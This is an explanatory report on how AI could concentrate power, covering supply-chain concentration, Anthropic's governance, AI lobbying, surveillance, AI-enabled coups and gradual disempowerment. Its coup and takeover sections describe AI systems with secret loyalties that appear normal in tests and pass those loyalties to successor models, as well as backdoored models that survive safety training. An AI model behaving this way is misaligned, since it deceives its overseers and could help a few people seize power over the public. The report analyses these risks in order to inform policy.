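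Fabricated content can also do harm when people don't believe it. If everyone knows that videos can be faked, a politician caught on a real video can dismiss it as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested it in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation kept more support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so video may offer less protection now. Discounting everything makes people hard to inform as well as hard to fool, and election officials surveyed for the midterms were worried about this loss of trust.

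Small effects can also decide close elections. In a two-candidate race, each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so reversing the result takes just over half the margin. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. If 269 of his voters there had chosen Al Gore instead, Gore would have won. None of the experiments described here could detect an effect that small. A campaign can't know in advance which race will be so close, and its opponents will be trying to win the same voters, but a company whose feed or chatbot reaches voters in every state doesn't have to guess where the close race will be.

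## How control of chips, models and money becomes concentrated

A company that biases its chatbot's answers has less influence if users can easily switch to many other chatbots. The risk from this power to shape opinion therefore depends on how many companies supply AI, which suppliers those companies rely on, and who makes decisions inside them.

### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They take each company's share of the market in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

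HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If four companies have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred companies with 1% each score 100. US competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is between five and six for 1,800 and just over three for 3,000.

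A high score does not prove market power. A company may be large because its product is better, and two rivals can compete fiercely. The score also depends on how analysts define the market.

### From chip-making machines to chatbots

The model behind a chatbot runs on AI chips in a data centre, which often belongs to a cloud company that rents out computing. To make each AI chip, manufacturers join a processor to very fast memory in a step called advanced packaging. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet light machines needed to print the processor's finest circuits.

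Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put these steps on one scale, using mostly 2025 market data.

| Step | Main suppliers | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Chip design software | Top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
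| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| AI chips | Nvidia, 86% | at least 7,396 | at most 1.4 |
| Cloud computing | Top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Models | Largest, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

For AI chips, Akimitsu gives only the leading share, 86%, so the table shows the lowest possible score, 86 squared. The cloud figure is a little out of date. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 67% of cloud infrastructure spending in the second quarter of 2026. Even if they had split that equally, the index would be almost 1,500.

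Akimitsu gives no score for applications, the products built on models. They hardly form a single market, since a legal research tool doesn't compete with a companion chatbot. A small firm can enter by renting someone else's model. But Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that such firms often depend on infrastructure from a few large companies, which can also build their own models into software that people already use.

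Concentration therefore tends to rise from the products people use back to the raw materials, though not at every step. The data exaggerate this contrast, partly because the gallium score counts countries rather than companies, and several Chinese producers could in principle compete with one another. This matters less when their government acts for all of them, as it did when it required export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

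The figure for models has a bigger problem because it comes from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Its customers have chosen a product designed for switching between models, and about 66% of their use in July 2026 was of Chinese models. Their choices are weak evidence of what ordinary people do, since many may use one chatbot for everything. Akimitsu also finds that models are highly concentrated by country, with a score of 5,539 in early 2026, because nearly all model developers are American or Chinese.

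Upstream suppliers' main power is that they can stop production. If a metal makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by only 0.1%, but nobody can make the chip without the metal. ASML could prevent a company from getting advanced chips, but it can't influence what people believe by making a chatbot favour a candidate. Developers and social media companies do have that kind of influence, though by Akimitsu's figures the developers face the most competition of anyone in the chain.

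Akimitsu's data also suggest that some of the upstream concentration could be reversed. China refines 79% of the world's cobalt but has only 1.3% of the reserves, so its position comes from the refineries it built. Other countries could build refineries too, though this would take years and Chinese refineries could undercut the new ones on price.

### Who owns the chips

Making AI chips and owning them are separate businesses. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

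OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power. Anthropic's comes mainly from Google and Amazon, and Google sells a competing model. Marciniak warns about this overlap, in which the same company can be a developer's supplier, investor and rival. Such a supplier could favour its own model when chips are short, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together used probably less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10% to 15%. A newcomer could in theory rent some of the rest, but usually from one of the same five owners.

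### Why it is hard to catch up

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in 2025 that economies of scale and scope push the market for the most capable models towards a few companies. Economies of scale arise because a developer pays for training once, however many people use the model:

cost per user = (training cost ÷ number of users) + cost of serving one user

Suppose training costs $2 billion and serving one user costs $5 a year. A company with 10 million users would need $205 from each to cover its costs in the first year, while one with 500 million would need only $9. This advantage of size is weaker than for ordinary software, because every answer uses chips and electricity, so the serving cost stays at $5 per user however many users a company has.

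Economies of scope arise because one model can write code, translate contracts and answer medical questions. A company that sells to all three kinds of customer can spread the cost of training across them. A company that specializes in contracts has to recover that cost from lawyers alone or rent a model from a larger company.

The sums at the top of the market are now far larger than in this example. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing, according to its filing to sell shares to the public (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Its customers, however, can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic therefore faces strong competition for customers but must pay its suppliers whether or not those customers stay. A new rival would have to find investors willing to take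 the same risk without an existing business to reassure them.

A company with enough money may still be unable to buy the chips it needs, because TSMC can package only a limited number and companies with large cloud businesses can reserve them well in advance. Marciniak adds that cloud companies can offer credits to young AI firms, which helps those firms start but may tie them to one supplier.

Developers also use their models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. A developer can do this with its best model before anyone outside has access to it, so a small lead could grow. How fast it grows depends on what limits research. A better model helps if the main limit is the number of skilled programmers, but if it is the number of chips available for experiments, the developer with the most chips has the advantage.

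### Who decides at Anthropic

A handful of people may control each AI developer, even when several compete. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, shows how this can work. The company has five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
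| A | The public, and the founders as individuals | The other 49.9% |
| E | Employees | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

Anthropic warns in the filing that holders of Class A shares will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' special share has no economic value, so they could give away 98% of their wealth in the company and keep their votes. Each has pledged to give away 80%. Unless a majority of the founders agree on how to use the special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The special share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

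The trust is meant to protect Anthropic from investors who might want it to put profit ahead of safety. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. If ordinary shareholders could replace the board, a costly safety commitment might last only as long as they tolerated it. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, and they include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve.

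However, a right to elect most of the board does not guarantee control of it. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), in early October, before the new arrangements, the trust had left one of its four seats on the seven-member board empty. The trust's directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees also choose their own successors, and the trust's governing agreement is not public.

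The founders also have some say over who joins the board. The trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, so it doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

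In Pettit's terms, the trust is a check on the founders and investors, but the people who use Claude can't question or remove the trustees. Giving ordinary shareholders more votes wouldn't solve this, because whoever could afford the most shares would get the most votes. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but they still have influence over it because it would struggle to operate without their chips.

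Founder control is common in the industry. Mark Zuckerberg has extra votes at Meta, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic is unusual mainly because a trust can outvote its founders on the board.

### From money to political influence

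Companies can use their wealth to influence the rules that govern them, and AI companies are spending more on lobbying. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, based on official disclosures, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million lobbying the US government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier.

Part of this growth is newcomers catching up. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, while Google and Microsoft stayed at roughly $6.5 million and $5 million (*Financial Times*, cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*). These sums are tiny beside the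 cost of computing, so the companies could easily spend much more. The disclosures don't show what the money achieved, and some of the companies lobby for more oversight.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and a few wealthy individuals had given over $180 million to political groups linked to the industry before the 2026 midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

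The Leading the Future network wants light AI regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. An opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. It has significant backing from Anthropic, which gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the nonprofit didn't spend the money on elections.

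The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress in a Democratic primary. Sledge (2026) calculated from official records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

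The general election went badly for the AI industry. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing a Republican Senate candidate, whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline". She lost, and most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost too. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

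These results are good evidence that AI companies can't simply buy elections, at least when voters dislike their product. But a donor can gain influence without winning a close race. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and Leading the Future's money in the general election went mostly to safe seats. Money spent on a candidate who is going to win anyway can't change the result, so its likely purpose is to gain the candidate's goodwill. Spending against a candidate can also warn other politicians, an effect that election results wouldn't show. For example, a state legislator who saw opponents spend over $8 million against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill.

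Governments also depend on these companies. Industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford figures cited in Daly's *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (2026). Marciniak describes research showing that universities have fallen behind in the fields that need the most computing, which leaves fewer independent experts to check the companies' claims. A government outside the United States and China that wants to use AI on a large scale will probably have to rent American computing power, and it may hesitate to fine a supplier that runs its tax office's software. Companies depend on governments too, since a powerful state can cut them off from chips, materials or customers. Such a state could also use AI for its own purposes, including keeping its rulers in power.

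### How far competition reaches

The market for models looks more competitive than the argument about concentrated power implies. Several developers are close rivals, and prices have fallen quickly. Stanford's 2025 *AI Index* found that the price of running a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

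Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, also put competitive pressure on the leading developers. Marciniak notes that in 2024 these models came much closer to the leading closed models on several benchmarks, and by late 2026 the best of them were only months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap would probably be larger if the leading developers were already pulling away by using AI to improve AI, although the comparison leaves out their unreleased models. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, however, which is a drawback for a government that doesn't want to rely on China.

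An open-weight model has a low price, and once users have downloaded it, the developer can't withdraw it or secretly change its political answers, as someone at xAI did by editing Grok's instructions. That removes some of the unchecked power that worries Pettit. However, any slant from the original training remains, and most people will use the model through a company that can add its own instructions. The developer can also decide not to release the next version.

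Cloud providers and chip designers face some competition. Google's share of the cloud market rose three percentage points between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while Amazon's fell three points, according to Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because it designs its own chips. Designing its own chips also makes Google less dependent on Nvidia.

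None of this reduces the concentration further upstream. Google's chips still need TSMC's packaging and memory from one of three companies, and TSMC still needs ASML's machines. An open-weight model is free to download, but running it for millions of people takes a data centre full of the same hardware. Competition between developers may even strengthen these suppliers, because cheaper chatbots attract more use, which requires more chips.

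## How AI could free rulers from needing other people's cooperation

Even someone who owns chips, models and a great deal of money needs soldiers, officials and workers to rule a country. These people can refuse to cooperate by disobeying an order, leaking a plan, going on strike or just working slowly. The worry is that AI could do their jobs and would not refuse.

People have stopped rulers before by refusing to carry out their orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out Yoon's order to drag the lawmakers out. Within hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers met and voted to end martial law.

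Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They explain this partly by the greater ability of large, peaceful movements to win over the soldiers and officials a government depends on. A movement can't win over drones that a government uses in place of soldiers.

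### How much refusal matters

A simple calculation illustrates the mechanism. Suppose an illegal order fails if even one person refuses it, and each person refuses with a probability of 1%, whatever the others do. If the order needs n people, then:

chance that nobody refuses = 0.99ⁿ

If the order needs 1,000 people, its chance of success is about 1 in 23,000. If AI did the work of 950 of them, the chance would rise to about 60%.

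The numbers are invented, and the assumptions favor the argument. A government can usually replace one stubborn officer, so a single refusal rarely stops it. The calculation applies better to a secret plan, which one leak can ruin. People also don't decide independently. Soldiers watch one another, so a refusal can spread through a regiment, and so can the fear of being the only one to refuse.

Copies of an AI model are even less independent of one another than soldiers are. A thousand copies with the same training and instructions will tend to respond alike. If the developer has successfully trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, all thousand would refuse a ruler who gave one, but otherwise there might be no refusals. The few people who train and instruct the model would then decide whether orders are obeyed, a decision that many soldiers used to make.

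### What governments already do with AI

Watching a population used to take an enormous staff. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and well over 100,000 informers for a country of some 16 million people. Facial recognition and software that reads messages can do part of this work with far fewer people.

The best evidence that AI surveillance helps a government control its people comes from China. "AI-tocracy" (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, compared local governments' purchases of facial recognition with reports of protests. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. Good weather normally makes protests more likely, but it had less effect in places that had already bought more facial recognition, which suggests that the technology prevented some protests. However, the study measured unrest through news reports, so local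 governments with more surveillance might also have hidden protests better. The data also predate the chatbot boom.

Russia has used facial recognition against individual protesters. In 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist, and police arrested him a few days later. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had probably used facial recognition to find him, and ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

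Democracies use similar tools, mostly for ordinary policing. By its own count, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests as a result. Some uses are closer to political surveillance. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Reading that many accounts by hand would take a large team, some of whom might object.

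People in a democracy have more ways to fight back. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020 after a false facial recognition match, sued the city. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based only on such a match. The technology may be much the same in Detroit and Moscow, but Detroit's police had to answer to a court.

Governments also control what people can say to one another. In 2013, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that might lead people to act together. This makes sense for a ruler who fears refusals, since one angry person is much less dangerous than a crowd. The same researchers later estimated that people working for the Chinese government wrote about 448 million social media posts a year to distract the public.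 A language model could now write such posts. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom, reported in 2023 that laws in more than 20 countries required or encouraged online platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured speech.

Governments can also influence the political content of AI models. China's 2023 rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, a 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The American order is a much weaker form of control because it covers only what the government buys, but it could still affect the models other people use, since developers may not want to maintain a separate model for one customer.

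A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that a company can refuse to cooperate with a government. Anthropic wanted a veto over the military's use of its models for fully autonomous lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance, according to Open Forum's *Gods and demons*. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* reports that the administration stopped working with Anthropic, switched to OpenAI, and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". If strictly enforced, that label could have cut the company off from partners such as Nvidia and Google. About a week later, Anthropic was talking to the military again.

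Competition between developers reduces each company's power over the public, but the switch shows that it also makes it easier for a government to replace a company that says no. The switch doesn't prove that OpenAI accepted the uses Anthropic had ruled out.

These governments all still need officers to make arrests and officials to cancel visas. The evidence shows that AI makes surveillance and censorship cheaper, but the claim that rulers will be able to do without most of their staff is a forecast about much more capable systems.

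### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made that forecast in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They focus on systems that match or exceed human experts in areas such as weapons research, strategy and hacking. They identify three risk factors.

One risk is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. A president might plausibly argue that military AI, like soldiers, has to follow the commander-in-chief's orders without delay. But soldiers in many countries must also refuse clearly illegal orders. If the designers left out that exception, the president could use the system against parliament. The leader would need no technical skill, only the authority to decide how the state's AI systems work.

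Another danger is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its stated purpose but is disposed to serve one person or group. The person behind it might run an AI company, work at one, or have hacked into one. The AI would behave normally in tests and daily use, so a government might adopt it for important work. If developers then used that AI to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and very few people might have to keep the secret.

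Some evidence suggests that such loyalties could be hard to remove. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Detection looks more hopeful. In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data discovered the objective, and the team that could only query the model did not. These were simple cases that researchers had planted, so they reveal little about how well an expert with a company's full resources could hide a loyalty. They do suggest that outside inspectors need more than the ability to query a model.

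The third risk factor is exclusive access. A company might develop a powerful model months before its rivals and use it internally before releasing it. If a few executives could run huge numbers of copies without anyone checking what they asked for, they could use them to plan a seizure of power, design weapons or find weaknesses in military computers. In the past, they would have had to recruit experts for this work, any of whom could have gone to the police.

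These risks can reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide a loyalty in the systems a government buys, and a head of government could offer a company legal protection in return for its help. A conspiracy would still need people, but in terms of the earlier calculation, it might need 50 instead of 1,000. The report proposes rules for developers and governments to prevent this.

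### If one company pulls far ahead

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how exclusive access to AI could put a private company above the state. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, she argues, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI that finds flaws in software, commits fraud or controls drones. Eventually, every army would depend on AI for its defence.

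This may be tolerable while several companies have similar models, because a government can use one company's AI to check another's. The leading companies have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. But Cotra points out that a few months would matter far more if AI greatly accelerated AI research. If capability could be measured as a single number, for example, a company with a three-month lead would be about 1.2 times as capable as its nearest rival if capability doubled every year, and eight times as capable if it doubled every month.

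A government might then have nothing to check the leader's AI except that same AI. In Cotra's example, people would have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude. If the company had trained the model to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be full of foreign double agents. The company could also refuse to sell its best model and instead use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

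This argument depends heavily on how fast progress becomes. If a chip shortage slowed research, or if competitors could copy the leader's methods, the gap might never grow large enough. A government could also act first. One reader replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation of AI companies was much more likely, which would replace the danger of an overly powerful company with that of an overly powerful president.

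Cotra considers trying to keep several companies at a similar level of AI capability, but a closer race gives each of them less time to make its AI safe. She would rather require companies to sell access to any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Someone outside each company would need to check that it followed both rules.

### The slow route

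People can lose their influence over those in power without anyone planning a coup. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that besides military power grabs she expects messier developments to matter a lot, such as AI making some people or a whole industry extremely rich. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take this idea furthest, arguing that people could permanently lose control of their societies through many separate decisions to replace a human with a better or cheaper machine.

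Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies and governments serve people at all. People control these systems partly through explicit acts, such as voting, boycotting a company or going on strike. The rest of their control is implicit and comes from being needed. A factory owner has to pay workers enough to turn up, and a state that wants taxes and recruits has to keep its citizens reasonably healthy and willing. The researchers think implicit control may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

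They apply this to three systems. The table sets out how each one could stop serving people, and how that would affect the others.

| System | What makes it serve people now | What AI could change | Effect on the other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what companies sell | More income goes to the owners of AI and less to workers | Owners have more money to influence policy and opinion |
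| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI produces, selects and spreads much of what people read and watch | People find it harder to agree on a problem and organise against it |
| State | Governments need people's taxes, work and military service | AI companies pay most of the taxes, and AI does most of the work | Governments have less reason to protect wages or free debate |

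Suppose a company replaces half its staff with AI and doubles its profits. It spends some of the profit lobbying against a tax on AI and some persuading the public that the tax would destroy jobs. The tax doesn't pass, so other companies replace their staff too. The government now gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, which gives it another reason to listen to them. Each step makes the next one easier, even if no one wants power for its own sake.

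Companies and governments that resist automation may fall behind those that don't. A firm in which people approve every decision, for example, could lose customers to a faster one that lets AI decide. The effects could also begin before AI can do the work. If employers expect AI to take over a job in five years, they have less reason to train anyone for it now, and young people have less reason to learn it.

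This argument links the harm to people's judgment with the concentration of power. If workers lose the leverage that comes from being needed, they have to rely more on votes, courts and public protest. Those work only if people can notice what is happening, tell good information from bad, and agree with strangers about what to do. People who get their facts, advice and company from a few AI systems might struggle to do these things just when they most need to. The experiments on judgment and persuasion fall far short of showing this, so this part of the argument is a plausible conjecture.

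Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps on a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI companies can pay more for the same resources. Relative disempowerment could look like success for years. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated everything. Rising wages today are therefore compatible with the theory, which makes it hard to test early.

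The closest comparison may be with countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that can fund itself by selling oil depends less on its citizens' taxes, and in 2001 Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged that finding in 2011, using data from a much longer period. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. If AI wealth works like oil wealth, countries with strong institutions could keep them, but it would be risky for other countries to wait until the money arrives to build theirs. The comparison is limited because even oil states still need human soldiers and police.

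*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a real weakness, because if progress stopped when AI could do half of all jobs, the people in the other half could still strike, and the state would still want their taxes. But the scenarios don't require sudden progress or an AI that rebels, so many of the doubts about AI takeovers don't apply to them.

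### A 23% estimate

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Forethought newsletter, November 2026), Torges estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up in control of the future through a deliberate seizure of power. By control, he means that they can choose civilisation's long-run direction and nobody can remove them. He assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

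By his estimates, more than half of this danger comes from routes in which a head of government takes part. The two most likely are an autocracy pulling ahead of its democratic rivals in AI (2% to 10%) and a democratic leader allying with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. He puts these lower mainly because a company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

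Torges gave each route a range, based partly on gut feeling and partly on a simple model whose inputs were also gut feelings, then added the midpoints. He acknowledges that the ranges are wide and that the total could reasonably be a few points lower. Including less likely routes might raise it to about 25%.

Torges's total is especially sensitive to his estimate of the chance that control of one country could become control of the world, which he needs for almost every route. He uses about 70% for a country gaining a decisive advantage over all others. Using 35% instead would roughly halve the total. He says he is fairly uncertain about the 70% figure.

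The 23% also applies only if both of Torges's conditions hold. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that they do, his estimate implies a chance of about 11.5% that they hold and this outcome follows. The estimate doesn't cover worlds where AI disobeys everyone, or gradual disempowerment. It also can't confirm the expert panel's 18% for centralised power, because that figure included inequality and covered only the next five years.

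So the number is one informed person's opinion, with no track record of similar events to check it against. It would be a mistake to choose between two policies because one seemed to lower it by three points. The ranking is more useful because it implies that rules for AI companies would leave out much of the danger unless they also limited what governments can do with AI. But even that conclusion depends on Torges's judgment that states can still restrain companies, which Cotra doubts.

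### What could stop it

Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing hard power, meaning military force, is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. An army is a large physical organisation, and its drones need fuel, spare parts and ammunition from people who can stop supplying them. A hacker who takes over one military network doesn't automatically control the others.

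But Steckler is writing about rogue AI, which would lack some of a president's advantages. The army already takes orders from the president, and its suppliers deliver because they are legally required to. A coup that begins with lawful authority might look like normal government until quite late. The practical difficulties are a better reason to doubt a takeover by a company than one by a president, and they are also a reason to be cautious about short timelines.

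AI's mistakes also offer some protection. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that AI agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and that this gap guards against a sudden AI takeover for now. The gap should also make it harder for a person to seize power using AI. If a plan had 100 steps and AI got each one right 99% of the time, it would get all 100 right only about 37% of the time. A careful plotter would check the work, but that would require either people, who might expose the plot, or more AI, which could also make mistakes.

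Skorburg expects the gap to close, and gives driverless taxis as an example of how reliability improves. Waymo began in a few sunny suburbs with safety drivers on board. By June 2026, its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. He worries more about how people will reorganise their work to suit AI than about a revolt, which brings him closer to Kulveit and colleagues.

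Others accept that AI will concentrate power but doubt that this must end in disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone doesn't show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. Power is still fairly spread out. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1%.

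The coup report tries to explain why correction would fail by describing how a plotter could do without the people who would normally refuse to help. Kulveit and colleagues' explanation is weaker because it needs the economy, culture and the state to fail together. A democracy could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income while its courts and elections still worked. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to prevent this. This would sometimes work, but AI companies lost most of the close races they spent money on in 2026, so their success is far from certain.

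Pettit would say that the objection sets too high a standard, since a ruler with unchecked AI would dominate people even without harming anyone. That is a good reason to want checks, though it doesn't support any particular prediction of catastrophe.

An unaccountable monopoly on AI is dangerous, but so is wide access that nobody can police. If a model could help someone build a terrible weapon, a society might need an authority strong enough to keep the model from spreading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore treats accountability and the ability to contest decisions as more important than the number of people with access.

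AI might also help citizens keep watch on those in power. In 2016, a group of Brazilians started Operação Serenata de Amor, a project whose software searched the expense claims of members of Congress for suspicious payments and published what it found. A few volunteers could not have checked all those receipts by hand. A chatbot can also help a voter understand a budget, compare a politician's promises with their votes, or write a request for official records. Rulers have always had staff to do this work, so ordinary people may gain more from getting it done cheaply.

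But a government can use the same tools on its citizens, and it has access to tax files, phone records and cameras that they don't. It can also withhold the records that a citizen's AI would need. Even after the AI finds a false expense claim, punishing the politician requires a prosecutor to bring a case, a court to hear it, and the police to enforce the judgment even when the politician tells them not to.

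## Human review of decisions made with AI

Most people experience the power that AI gives to others through ordinary decisions, such as whether to reject a job application, refuse a loan, stop a benefit, or hold someone in jail overnight. The usual safeguard is a person who checks the software's output before it takes effect. This check counts as oversight only if the person understands the output, can override it, and answers for the decision. European law already requires something like this, but research on reviewers' behavior suggests that the requirement often achieves little.

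### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as by denying them a loan. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask a human to intervene, give their side, and contest the decision. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or religion, face stricter limits.

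The word "solely" in Article 22 means a company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every decision and then saying that a person made it. Regulators and courts have partly closed this loophole. In 2018, EU data protection authorities said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that staff had played little more than a symbolic part when Uber removed some drivers from its app for alleged fraud, so Article 22 applied. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

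In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission's text would also let a company call automation necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The member states' governments seem to have dropped the restructuring from their own draft early in 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They agreed on a joint position in October, but final talks can't start until the European Parliament settles its position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing article stays in force until those talks produce a new law.

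### Article 14 of the AI Act

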